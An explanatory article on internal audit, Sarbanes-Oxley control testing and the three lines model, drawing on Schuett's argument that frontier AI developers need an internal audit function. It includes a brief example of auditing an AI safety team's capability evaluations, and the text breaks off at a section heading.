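# Internal audit between a company's self-assessment and external attestation: Sarbanes-Oxley practice and frontier AI developers

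## Three ways to check a company's controls

Internal audit is a team inside a company that tests whether the company's controls work and reports its findings to the board of directors, not to the managers who run those controls. It stands between two other checks. Managers assess their own controls, and an outside accounting firm gives a formal opinion on them. The arrangement is most developed in financial reporting, where the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to publish an assessment and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to publish an opinion too. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that companies building the most capable AI models should also have such a team to examine how they manage the risks of those models.

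### Controls and how they fail

An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or detect a particular error, fraud or breach. Suppose a company sells software to businesses and pays its salespeople commission. If it books revenue on a deal the customer has not agreed to, its accounts overstate its sales. The company therefore requires a manager to approve each sales contract before the finance department books the revenue. This is a preventive control, because it acts before the error reaches the accounts. If the finance department also compared booked revenue with signed contracts every month, that would be a detective control, because it would find errors already in the accounts.

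Accountants use the same term for the whole system of such procedures. The most often cited definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private group of accounting and finance associations. In 1992 COSO described internal control as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" of efficient operations, reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, kept only the part about financial reporting when it wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. Some commenters had asked the SEC to include risk management and corporate governance. The SEC declined, explaining in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) that it read the Act as concerned with financial reporting, that many companies already thought the narrower version costly, and that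 outside accountants had not traditionally tested anything beyond it. A drug maker can therefore truthfully report effective controls under Sarbanes-Oxley even if its laboratory safety procedures are failing.

Assurance is an evidence-backed statement, made to someone who depends on it, that controls work as described. Shareholders of the software company cannot go through its contract files, so they depend on someone else to tell them whether the approval rule works. The word "reasonable" in COSO's phrase means that this assurance is limited. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US public companies, warns in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control, that people can get around controls by colluding and that managers can override them. For example, a salesperson and the approving manager could agree to pass a sham contract,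 and the company would then record false revenue with the required approval on file.

Under that standard, a control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time, in the normal course of their work. The approval rule could fail in either way. Suppose it covers the main contract but not side letters, and a salesperson uses a side letter to give the customer a right to cancel. The company could then book sales that the customer may cancel even if managers follow the rule, which is a deficiency in design. If the rule does cover side letters but managers approve contracts a week after finance has booked the revenue, or an assistant without the authority approves them instead, the deficiency is in operation.

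A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of several, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. "Material" means, roughly, large enough to matter to an investor. The test is whether such a misstatement could get through, so a material weakness can exist even when the accounts are correct. For example, every contract that skipped approval may turn out to be genuine. Late approvals may not be a material weakness if another control, the monthly comparison of revenue with signed contracts, is precise enough to catch any large false sale. The PCAOB has a middle grade, the significant deficiency, for problems that are less severe than a material weakness but deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting.

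### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required US public companies to keep accounting controls. Congress passed it after the SEC uncovered widespread undisclosed and illegal corporate payments. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, also required companies to check those controls and publish the result.

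Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statements, and that they are responsible for the internal controls and have evaluated them. They must also certify that they have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. The audit committee oversees financial reporting and both the internal and outside auditors.

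Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting each year and publish the assessment in the annual report. Under the SEC's rules, management must name the framework it used, such as COSO's, and state whether the controls are effective. It cannot merely say that it found nothing to suggest they are ineffective, and it cannot call them effective if there is even one material weakness. Management must also keep evidence for its conclusion, and it cannot delegate the assessment to the outside auditor.

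Section 404(b) requires the outside accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management", in the words of the U.S. Code. Under the PCAOB's standard, the firm also tests the controls itself and gives its own opinion on whether they are effective. Smaller companies are exempt from this attestation. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require it only of companies with at least $2 billion in public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold), as the law firm Goodwin reported in *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The law professor Georgiev (2026), who urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in that form, noted that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would then be exempt.

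Section 404 assigns duties to management and the accounting firm. It does not require an internal audit function or mention one. The SEC made clear in 2003 that managers need not test controls themselves and may delegate the work to staff they supervise, so a company can meet section 404(a) with or without internal auditors.

### The three checkers compared

Schuett distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". Outside corporate governance, the term means any audit that an organisation's own staff carry out, rather than a third party. Within corporate governance, it means a specific function that evaluates a company's risk management, control and governance and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. The head of this function is often called the chief audit executive. In the common "three lines" model, internal audit is the third line, after the people who run the business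 and those who support and challenge them.

If the software company's chief financial officer asks two accountants from another office to review the contract files, their work is part of management's self-assessment. They answer to the officer, who must sign the certification and who decides what happens to their findings. Their review is an internal audit in the loose sense, but from here on "internal audit" means only the function that reports to the board.

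| | Self-assessment | Internal audit | External attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | Managers, or staff working under them | A team within the company that answers to the board | A registered accounting firm |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| Who receives the result | Investors and the SEC, through the annual report | The board, usually through its audit committee | Shareholders and the board, in a report that the company must publish |
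| Access | Complete, since managers run the controls | From inside and all year round, so far as the board backs it | Whatever the firm needs for its opinion; if the company restricts its work, it may not give one |

The company pays the checkers in every case, and an accounting firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy, much as an employee has with an employer. But the firm is legally separate from the company and must meet independence rules, while an internal auditor works for the company under examination. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's standard-setting body, accepts this even when arguing for the profession. Its paper *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, which presses for changes to the PCAOB's rules, describes "complete independence from management" as the defining characteristic of internal audit. Yet the paper's proposed wording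 keeps the PCAOB's remark that internal auditors "are not independent from the entity". The two statements are compatible because the first is only about independence from managers, which depends on a set of arrangements between the audit team and the board.

The three checks differ more sharply in who can read the results. Management's assessment and the accounting firm's opinion are public. Internal audit writes its reports for the board, and outsiders do not normally see them. An internal auditor can therefore describe an embarrassing problem in detail without alarming the market, but investors get no direct assurance from internal audit. They benefit only if the board or the outside auditor acts on the reports.

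Managers know the most about the controls, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. The accounting firm starts with less knowledge but has strong leverage to get access. Under the PCAOB's standard, if the company restricts the scope of its work, the firm must either decline to give an opinion or withdraw. Management's refusal to sign written statements about the controls counts as such a restriction. Section 303 of the Act also makes it unlawful for officers and directors to coerce or mislead the auditor of the financial statements in order to make those statements materially misleading. Section 404 gives internal auditors no comparable power or protection, so if a sales director keeps one away from the contract files, the auditor has to go to the board.

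### One control, three checkers

Suppose the software company booked revenue on 900 contracts last year, and each of the three now looks at the approval rule.

Management first writes down the control: who may approve a contract, when, and where the approval is recorded. Someone in the finance department then takes a few dozen contracts and looks for an approval on each. The SEC holds that inquiry alone will generally not support an assessment, so asking the sales director whether managers follow the rule would not be enough. The finance staff know the process well and can fix a fault the day they find it. But they report to the officer who has to sign, and that officer will not welcome a fault discovered in December.

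Internal audit might test the same control in much the same way, but with a different sample and for a different reader. A careful auditor would draw the sample from booked revenue and work back to the approvals, because a sample drawn from the file of approved contracts would miss the sales that nobody approved. Say the team examines 40 sales and finds six with an approval dated after the booking, all from one regional office in the last week of a quarter. It reports this to the audit committee, names the office, and recommends that the accounting software block any booking without an approval. The team can also ask questions that have little to do with the accounts, such as whether managers read the contracts they approve or whether the company is agreeing to terms it cannot meet.

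The accounting firm starts with the financial statements rather than the approval rule. It identifies revenue as an account that could be materially wrong, for example because the company might record sales that never took place. The firm then picks the controls that address this risk. It need not test the approvals if the monthly comparison would by itself catch any material false sale.

If the audit firm chooses to test the approval rule, it will often begin with a walkthrough. The auditor follows a single contract from signature to ledger, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks them what they are supposed to do. To find out whether the rule operates in practice, the auditor can ask staff, watch them, inspect documents or perform the control again. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest evidence, and expects more evidence where the risk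 is higher. The firm may also use some of internal audit's testing in place of its own if the internal auditors are competent and objective enough.

If the firm finds the same six late approvals, it has to judge how large a false sale could have gone undetected and whether another control would have stopped it, because a control can count as effective despite some deviations. If the firm finds a material weakness that still exists at the end of the financial year, it must give an adverse opinion, which investors will read in the annual report. The opinion depends on the state of the controls at that date. If the company installs the software block in September and it runs for long enough to be tested, the opinion can be clean even though approvals were unreliable for most of the year.

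The firm may instead decide that the late approvals are a minor deficiency. It then informs management in writing and tells the audit committee that it has done so, and the published opinion remains clean. That opinion covers the company's financial controls as a whole, so a shareholder who reads it learns nothing about contract approvals in the regional office. The firm is not required to look for faults that small, but internal audit can look for them whenever the board wants to know.

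## What internal audit does in management's Sarbanes-Oxley assessment

Gathering the evidence for management's yearly assessment under section 404(a) takes a lot of work. The companies in KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025) ("SOX" is short for Sarbanes-Oxley) averaged 546 key controls and 15,581 budgeted hours a year for the work. Internal auditors already test controls as part of their job, so managers often ask them to help, which the law allows. But the more of management's assessment internal auditors carry out, the less independently they can check it for the board.

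### From accounts to controls

The SEC does not prescribe a method for the assessment. It wrote in its 2003 rule that methods "will, and should, vary from company to company" (Federal Register, 2003), but it did set minimum requirements. Management must use a framework that is free from bias and complete enough to include everything that would change the conclusion. It must examine the design of the controls and test whether they operate, and it must keep evidence that the tests were sound and that it properly considered the results.

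The Act gives internal auditors no part in this work, so the IIA proposed one in *Internal Auditing's Role in Sections 302 and 404* (2004). The paper broadly leaves the decisions to managers and has internal auditors advise, test and follow up. It is non-binding advice, and the IIA has since rewritten the professional standards it was based on.

Management starts with the financial statements and identifies which accounts could be materially wrong, and how. Suppose the software company's 900 contracts brought in $180 million last year, and that it regards an error of $4 million as material. Revenue then belongs in the assessment, and one risk is that the company books a sale the customer has not agreed to. The SEC also expects the assessment to cover unusual transactions, the choice of accounting policies and controls against fraud. Internal audit can point out risks that managers have missed,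 but management must make the final choice of which risks to include. A wrongly omitted risk is hard to catch later because nobody tests the controls over it.

Next, management matches controls to each risk. The company's approval rule and monthly comparison address the risk of false sales. Many companies record these matches in a table called a risk and control matrix, which 83% of KPMG's respondents used. The IIA would have line managers, a project team or specialists write this documentation. Internal audit can share its own records of the process, advise on the format and check the result before the accounting firm sees it.

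Management then checks each control's design by asking whether the control would work if everyone followed it. A walkthrough of one contract might show whether approval comes before booking, whether the approver has the authority to refuse, and whether the rule covers side letters.

An internal auditor can easily start doing management's job at this point. Under the IIA's guidance, an auditor can recommend that the rule cover side letters and remain objective, but loses that objectivity by drafting, installing or running the new procedure, because the same person would later have to judge whether it works.

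### A sample of 25 with two approvals missing

Testing whether a control operates requires checking what people did. Internal auditors, finance staff or a contractor may pick the sample and inspect the records. The SEC's rule sets no sample size, but a tester might inspect 25 contracts, for example. Companies in KPMG's survey spent an average of 23 hours testing a control over individual transactions when the sample was 20 or more.

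The tester draws 25 sales from the revenue ledger and finds no recorded approval for two of them, a failure rate of 8%. If the same rate held across all 900 contracts, managers would have skipped about 72 approvals, on roughly $14 million of revenue. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1% to 26%, or 9 to 234 contracts. A clean result would not have proved much either, because if managers skip 8% of approvals, a random sample of 25 still has about a one-in-eight chance of containing no failures.

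The tester first finds out what happened. An approval may exist in an email that nobody filed. If both contracts came from one office in a week when its manager was on leave, the tester can examine that office more closely. The tester should not swap the two contracts for two others, or keep adding contracts until the rate looks tolerable. If nobody approved either contract, the control failed in operation, and management has a deficiency to grade.

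The two sales may be genuine and worth only $300,000 together, but the grade depends on how large a misstatement the missing approvals could have allowed. About 20 false sales of average size would total $4 million, and 72 unapproved contracts a year could include that many. The grade therefore depends on whether finance's monthly comparison would have caught them. If finance compares every sale and did so properly all year, it probably would have, and management could reasonably call the missing approvals less than a material weakness. If finance compares only contracts above $500,000, it would miss 20 false sales of $200,000 each, and the case for a material weakness is strong. Management also has to consider related problems together, because the SEC considers that several significant deficiencies can add up to a material weakness.

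Internal audit may report the facts of the failure, estimate how much revenue was exposed and give its view of the grade. Management decides the grade, and the chief executive and chief financial officer answer for that decision when they certify the company's reports. If the company needs an outside attestation, the accounting firm grades the failure separately for its own opinion and may disagree with management.

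In March 2016, the SEC settled a case over how management had graded its control deficiencies. Magnum Hunter Resources, an oil and gas company, had grown too fast for its accounting staff to keep up. According to the SEC, the company and two senior finance officers improperly concluded that it had no material weakness. An outside consultant had led the documentation and testing of the controls. The SEC charged the consultant and the audit partner, but it also charged the officers. Its order against the company attributed the failures partly to the two officers' misjudgment of deficiencies that the company had already identified. As the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Financial Reporting and the Law* (2016), the orders also made clear that companies must fully document why a significant deficiency is not a material weakness. The software company would therefore need a written explanation of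 why the monthly comparison would have caught the false sales.

The managers who run the process then have to fix the fault. Say the tester found the missing approvals in July and the company installed the software block in September. To retest, someone would try to book an unapproved contract, check who can switch the block off, and look at sales from the autumn. Internal audit may do the retest, provided it did not design the block. Management's conclusion concerns the last day of the financial year, so testing early leaves time to fix and retest faults, while a company that first looks in late December may have none. In KPMG's survey, 63% of companies tested in two phases each year.

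Finally, management publishes its conclusion and any material weakness it has found. Internal audit may advise on what to report and coordinate with the accounting firm, but it cannot reach the conclusion for management. Management's responsibility, in the IIA's words, "cannot be delegated or abdicated". Managers can hand over nearly all of the work, but they remain responsible for the conclusion even if the work is poor.

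### When internal audit's tests become management's

According to the SEC, staff who test for management must be "acting under the supervision of management", while the IIA claims that internal audit is completely independent of management. An internal auditor who tests 25 contracts on the chief financial officer's instructions cannot fit both descriptions. Regardless of internal audit's place in the organisation chart, the auditor is part of the self-assessment when doing that work.

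The board may want to know whether the approval rule works and whether management assessed its controls honestly and well. An internal auditor who has no part in approving contracts can judge with some independence whether the rule works, even when testing it for management. But the same auditor cannot independently judge management's assessment, because that would mean checking their own tests.

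The IIA's 2004 paper recommends that internal auditors test whether controls work, partly because outside auditors can then rely more on the results. It does not treat this testing as a threat to objectivity. It also recommends that internal auditors independently assess management's testing. Either role is reasonable alone, but a team that does both for the same control is assessing its own work. The profession still wants to combine the two roles. In March 2026 the IIA (2026) asked Congress to write internal audit into the Act, with a role in giving assurance to boards and executives "while supporting SOX compliance".

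How much independent assurance the board gets depends largely on who does the testing. If internal audit tests for management, the board gets a tester who has no stake in the sales department's record and can take the two missing approvals to the audit committee if the chief financial officer plays them down. But the board has no independent check on the testing itself. If the internal auditors drew their sample from the file of approved contracts, they would miss every unapproved sale, and nobody else inside the company may be in a position to notice. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to discuss any such loss of objectivity with the audit committee before taking on the work. The committee can then ask someone else to review the tests, though telling the committee alone does not make the auditors independent.

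A company can instead set up a separate controls team, for example within finance, and have internal audit review its work. The internal auditors might repeat five of the 25 tests, draw ten more sales from the ledger and read the memo in which management graded the deficiency. Because they did none of the original work, they can give the board a more independent opinion on whether to trust the assessment than if they had done the testing themselves. But they see fewer of the controls first-hand, and the company has to pay for two teams, which may be too much for a small one.

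If the chief financial officer hires and instructs an outside firm to test controls, the firm's tests are still part of the company's self-assessment. The firm's staff have no careers inside the company to protect, but the firm may want its contract renewed. Internal audit can review the firm's work as it would a controls team's, which gives the board much the same assurance. But if internal audit hires the firm to help with its own testing, internal audit cannot independently review the result.

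The accounting firm that audits the company cannot take over management's assessment. The SEC lets the firm help document the controls if management is actively involved, but testing them for management would put the firm's independence in doubt, even if management accepted responsibility for the work.

### Who does the testing in practice

From April to June 2025, KPMG surveyed 146 people who manage Sarbanes-Oxley programmes about who was responsible for each part of the work in the 2024 financial year. KPMG sells services in this area, and some of the respondents were its clients. Of the respondents, 73% came from companies in the SEC's category for the largest public companies. In the table, the second line includes departments such as risk and compliance.

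| Activity | Internal audit | Outside provider | Second line | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks and scope | 36% | 7% | 28% | 26% |
| Testing design | 50% | 19% | 17% | 11% |
| Testing operation | 53% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| Coordinating repairs | 38% | 7% | 29% | 23% |

Internal audit was thus by far the most common tester. Finance or the second line tested the operation of controls at 22% of companies, so at most about a fifth of this sample had a separate controls team do this testing. The figures do not show how often internal audit then reviewed that team's work.

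The other rows are more troubling for independence. More than a third of companies made internal audit responsible for choosing the scope, and a similar share had it coordinate repairs, although the IIA would have a project team and line managers lead these tasks. Coordinating a repair is different from designing one, but a function that chooses the controls, tests them and organises the repairs has little of the assessment left that it can review independently.

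Finance owned the whole Sarbanes-Oxley programme at 62% of the companies KPMG surveyed, and internal audit owned it at 33%. Internal audit was in charge at 41% of companies with revenue below $5 billion, but at only 14% of those above $25 billion. Smaller companies, which are less able to afford two teams, are therefore more likely to put internal audit in charge.

A second survey gives a much higher figure. The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit, mostly in the United States, between October and December 2025. In its *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), 80% of audit heads at listed companies outside financial services said they were responsible for the Sarbanes-Oxley programme. The foundation disclosed in *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026) that the audit-software company Optro, formerly AuditBoard,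 sponsored the survey. Different questions probably explain much of the gap between 80% and 33%. KPMG asked which department owns the programme or where it reports. The foundation asked audit heads to name every area they were responsible for besides internal audit, and an audit head who runs the testing for a programme that finance owns could well have named it.

Both surveys found that the work takes up much of internal audit's time. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, audit heads at organisations subject to Sarbanes-Oxley allotted 30% of their audit plan to financial reporting, including Sarbanes-Oxley testing, compared with 4% elsewhere. KPMG found that 52% of departments that took part in Sarbanes-Oxley programmes spent more than 40% of their hours on them. A third spent more than 60%, up from 22% two years earlier. The average is about 45%, using the midpoint of each of KPMG's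 bands. This may be higher than the Foundation's 30% because KPMG counted only departments that do this work.

The hours spent on this work leave less time for other audits. According to the Internal Audit Foundation, audit heads covered by Sarbanes-Oxley gave 11% of their plan to reviews of operations, compared with 22% for other audit heads. Part of that difference must reflect the kinds of organisation involved, since the group without Sarbanes-Oxley includes many government bodies and universities. In the first years of the Act, an article in Compliance Week urged internal auditors to consider declining to lead the section 404 work, because it put at risk their objectivity and their ability to focus on higher-risk areas. At the software company, for instance, a team busy matching approvals to bookings has less time to check whether the company is signing contracts it cannot fulfil.

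The choice of tester would matter more at companies that no longer need an outside attestation. The SEC estimates that its May 2026 proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of registrants from attestation, the law firm Gibson Dunn reported in *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Management would still have to do its own assessment under section 404(a). In *The 404(a) opportunity*, KPMG suggests that internal auditors at such companies ask how they will give the audit committee "sufficient, independent assurance" over that assessment. Where internal audit already does management's testing, it would have to hand some of that testing to someone else before it could give this assurance.

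## The three lines model

Companies ask internal auditors to test controls for management, run compliance programmes or manage risk across the business. Jobs like these can make the auditors part of the work they are supposed to check. The IIA's three lines model is a general scheme for distinguishing management's work from internal audit's.

### The roles

The IIA has published three versions of the model, in 2013, 2020 and 2026. It released the latest on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new version keeps the core structure of the 2020 version, so the 2020 text, which is fuller, is still a good guide to the roles.

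In that text, the IIA makes the board answerable to shareholders and others with an interest in the company. The board decides how much risk the company may take, gives management the authority and money to pursue its goals, and sets up an internal audit function.

The first and second lines are both part of management. The first line delivers products and services to customers, and the IIA also includes support staff such as human resources in it. At the software company, the first line includes the sales team, the engineers and the finance staff who book revenue. In the second line, specialists in areas such as compliance or information security advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions, but the first line remains responsible for its risks. A sales director who signs a contract that the company cannot fulfil is responsible for that risk even if a compliance officer read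 the contract first.

Internal audit examines the work of both lines and gives the board and management assurance and advice. External assurance providers, such as the accounting firm, are outside the three lines. They provide additional assurance where the law requires it or where the board or management asks for it.

The lines are roles and need not match the units on an organisation chart. One team, or even one person, can have both first- and second-line duties. All three lines work at the same time, so the numbers do not describe a sequence.

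### From "lines of defense" to "lines"

The idea is older than the IIA's version. The UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique by Protecht, which sells risk management software. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors drew a diagram of the lines in 2010, and the IIA adapted it in 2013.

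The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) distinguished three lines: functions that own risks, functions that oversee them and functions that provide independent assurance. Its examples of the second line were financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance. The diagram placed senior management above all three lines. The IIA thought risk management was normally strongest with "three separate and clearly identified lines of defense", and it treated combined lines as an exception, mostly for small organisations.

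Critics found this too defensive and too rigid. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *IIA Sets Exposure Period for Proposed Updates to Three Lines of Defense*, they complained that the model ignored opportunities and could reinforce silos between departments. In 2020 the IIA dropped "defense" from the name, moved the first two lines inside management and let companies blend them, but it kept internal audit as separate as before. The 2013 paper said the second line "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, and the 2020 text says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to.

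The 2026 version covers coordination and overlapping duties in more detail. A companion statement deals with enterprise risk management, the practice of managing a company's risks together rather than department by department. The IIA divides this practice into identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risks. Internal audit can contribute assurance and advice. According to Protecht, internal auditors may run a workshop to identify risks and may advise on responses, but they must not own the risks or choose the responses.

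### The size of a risk and the reliability of the estimate

The difference between the second and third lines is easiest to see in what their heads tell the board. Suppose the software company's chief risk officer reports that contracts the company cannot fulfil could cost $6 million in refunds and penalties next year. The board has set a limit of $8 million, so it may let the company take on more custom work.

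The chief audit executive reports on how far the board can trust the $6 million estimate. Internal auditors compare the risk team's list with the revenue ledger and find that the list omits 90 of the 900 contracts. They also find that the estimates came from sales managers, who earn commission on the same deals, and that last year's estimate was $3 million while the actual cost was $5 million. If this year's estimate is too low by the same proportion, the cost will be $10 million, above the board's limit.

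The chief audit executive should tell the board this but leave the new estimate to the risk team. If internal audit produced the official figure, it would have to check its own work next year. The chief risk officer already has that problem, because they chose the method and accepted the sales managers' estimates. Even an honest and capable risk officer may miss a fault in their own method.

Giving the second line direct access to the board does not solve this problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wants banks to have an independent risk function under a chief risk officer with access to the board. The IIA accepts such arrangements and thinks they can give the second line a degree of independence even from top executives. But the risk officer's advice and challenge are still part of how management reaches decisions. If the officer persuades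 the sales director to cap custom work at 50 contracts, the board needs someone else to tell it whether the cap was sensible.

### Three hard cases

A compliance team may both write rules and check whether people follow them. Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined* observes that some second-line testing groups have such mature methods and reports that they "often resemble audit functions". If the software company's compliance team writes a rule against side letters and then inspects 50 contracts, it can give useful evidence about the sales staff, because it did not sign the contracts. But it cannot easily judge its own rule. The rule might cover letters but not emails, and the team might test only for letters because it was thinking only of letters when it wrote the rule. Separating the writers from the testers would help, but if both groups report to the same compliance chief, that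 person is still responsible for both the rule and the assessment of it. The testing therefore belongs to the second line, and internal audit should examine both the rule and the tests.

An AI company's safety team is harder to assign to a single line. Say the team builds and runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether a new model could help someone break into computer systems. It concludes that the company can release the model. The team does first-line work when it builds safeguards into the product and second-line work when it challenges the product managers' plan to release. It is not a third line in either case, even if it reports to the board, because management uses the team's judgment to decide on the release.

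Internal audit would ask whether the tests could have revealed the dangerous ability, for example whether the team gave the model the tools and number of attempts that a real attacker would have. Auditors could also check whether the team set the pass mark before it saw the results, and whether the board heard about the bad results as well as the good ones. Most auditors could answer the last two questions from records. Few have the technical knowledge to answer the first, so internal audit might need to hire specialists, and it should choose them itself rather than take the safety team's recommendation.

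The third case is a chief audit executive who also runs risk management. At the software company, the $6 million estimate would then come from the chief audit executive's own staff. Under the 2020 text, internal audit is not independent of that work, and a board that wants independent assurance on it must get it from a qualified third party. A deputy in internal audit could not provide that assurance, because the deputy reports to the person whose staff made the estimate.

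The IIA's summaries of the 2026 statements emphasize safeguards more. With appropriate safeguards, a chief audit executive may take on second-line responsibilities and supervise other assurance functions. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), from an association of company secretaries and lawyers, had warned about self-review and asked the IIA not to present overlapping roles as the default. Protecht considers the final safeguards sensible but doubts that they resolve every concern. It suggests that a less charitable reader could see internal audit expanding into the risk team's work.

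Practitioners seem less worried. In a survey for the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 80% of audit and risk professionals reported no shared responsibilities that put internal audit's independence at risk. This is weak evidence because many of them were judging their own arrangements. A board can more usefully ask who could tell it that the chief audit executive's risk estimate is wrong. If the only people who could do so work for that executive, the safeguards are not enough.

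### One map of who checks which risk

With so many people checking, a board may receive four reports on one risk and none on another. Combined assurance, which the IIA now calls integrated assurance, is an attempt to prevent this by coordinating the checks. Its basic tool is a map that lists the company's main risks and who examines each. The software company's map might begin like this:

| Risk | First line | Second line | Internal audit | Outside firms |
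|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a sale the customer has not agreed to | Finance compares revenue with contracts monthly | Controls team tests 25 sales | Tests 40 sales | Accounting firm tests approvals |
| Promising work the company cannot deliver | Sales managers rate their own deals | Risk team adds up the ratings | No audit | No test |
| Losing customers' data | Engineers restrict access | Security team reviews access yearly | Last audit four years ago | Security firm tests systems yearly |

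In the first row, three groups test much the same control. Some of this overlap is necessary, because the accounting firm needs evidence for its own opinion. But internal audit could rely more on the controls team's tests and spend the time it saves on the second row, where only the team that uses the sales managers' ratings checks them. The IIA's professional standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work, as the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) explains.

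The third row shows a limit of the method, because the map does not record whether the yearly access review is thorough or whether the security firm tests the systems that hold the data. A company that only counted filled cells could consider this risk well covered and move auditors away from it, even if nobody examines it properly.

Drawing the map also takes time. ACCA's *Integrated assurance* cites a speaker from Barclays who said that mapping one area of the bank had taken nine months, though it had improved relationships within the business. In a 2026 survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, cited by the IIA, 60% of organisations had not started on integrated assurance or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature version.

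People disagree about who should draw the map. The IIA favours internal audit, which can look across the whole organisation and has access to the board. Protecht's head of risk research, who once built such a map from the second line, thinks the risk team is better placed because it works more closely with the first line. Either team could draw it, but if the risk team does, internal audit should check how that team has described its own coverage. Regulators may also limit how far the lines can merge their work. *Integrated vs coordinated assurance*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, suggests that regulators who want clear separation will accept coordinated plans more readily than full integration.

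### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism of the model comes from banking, where it is especially popular. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had failed partly because the lines were blurred. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the front line, whose pay depended on revenue, also had more status than the staff in compliance, risk and audit. Under those conditions the model can give a board false security, because directors see three groups checking a trading desk even though two of them cannot make the traders change anything.

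The Commission wanted separate lines, more authority for the control functions and personal responsibility for particular non-executive directors, but it did not recommend abandoning the model. Its call for separate lines is in tension with the IIA's later decision to let companies blend the first and second lines. The IIA can reply that specialists who work beside the business learn more and influence more decisions, and that it kept internal audit separate. It also acknowledges that the law requires more separation at some regulated financial firms. The Commission's advice looks safer for a bank where traders already outrank risk managers.

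Defenders of the model often blame its failures on poor implementation. *The three lines of defence*, on the trade site Risk.net, reported that banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander had revised their versions, and that some banks found it costly to place risk controllers in the first line. One senior risk manager at a large US bank put progress towards a mature model at 80%, up from 30% three or four years before. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, still described problems "large and small" and said that people periodically saw the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both. No failure can count as evidence against the design if every failure is blamed on implementation. A comparison with companies that do not use the model would be more informative, but it is difficult because most listed companies have adopted it,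 as Schuett notes.

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, proposed adding a fourth line made up of outside auditors and bank supervisors. They pointed to control failures such as the frauds at Société Générale in 2008 and UBS in 2011. They wanted closer coordination among internal auditors, outside auditors and supervisors, whose work is closely related. For instance, a supervisor who has seen the same fault at five banks could tell the auditors at a sixth where to look. They also warned that poor information flows among the three groups could create new problems.

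The IIA had already accepted in 2013 that outsiders "can be considered as additional lines of defense", while noting that they generally gather less information about risk than the company's own lines. The disagreement is over how closely outsiders should be involved in the company's system of controls. Closer contact would help them find problems. But managers may take less care if they treat the supervisor as one more layer of their own controls, and an outside auditor who becomes part of a client's controls can no longer judge those controls independently. Regular meetings between the company, its supervisor and its outside auditor would provide much of the benefit without these risks.

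Leech and Hanlon (2016), whom Schuett lists among the critics, proposed five lines of assurance, with the board and top executives as separate lines. The IIA concedes in its 2020 text that the board's roles logically form a line too, but says it avoided the label to prevent confusion. The omission matters if directors come to think that the three lines handle risk for them.

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), quoted by Schuett, were more favourable, calling the model "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". This praise is relative to the alternatives, and a carefully articulated system may still not prevent many losses.

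In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the risk commentator Norman Marks doubts that the model still has a use. He prefers the 2026 wording to earlier versions but thinks its second line is so broad that it might include finance, information security and even production supervisors. He would have limited it to assurance providers that report to management, and he asks what decision a board or executive would make differently because of the model. He is right that the line between the first and second is now vague, but the boundary around internal audit is clearer and does affect a board's decisions. The software company's board should not ask the chief risk officer to check the $6 million estimate, and it should hire an outsider if the chief audit executive also runs risk management.

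## What makes internal audit independent of management

The software company's chief audit executive is on the same payroll as the sales director and may hope for a bigger job there. Whether this person can still tell the board that the sales director's approvals are unreliable depends partly on character and partly on who holds certain powers over the audit team, such as the power to dismiss its head.

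### Independence and objectivity

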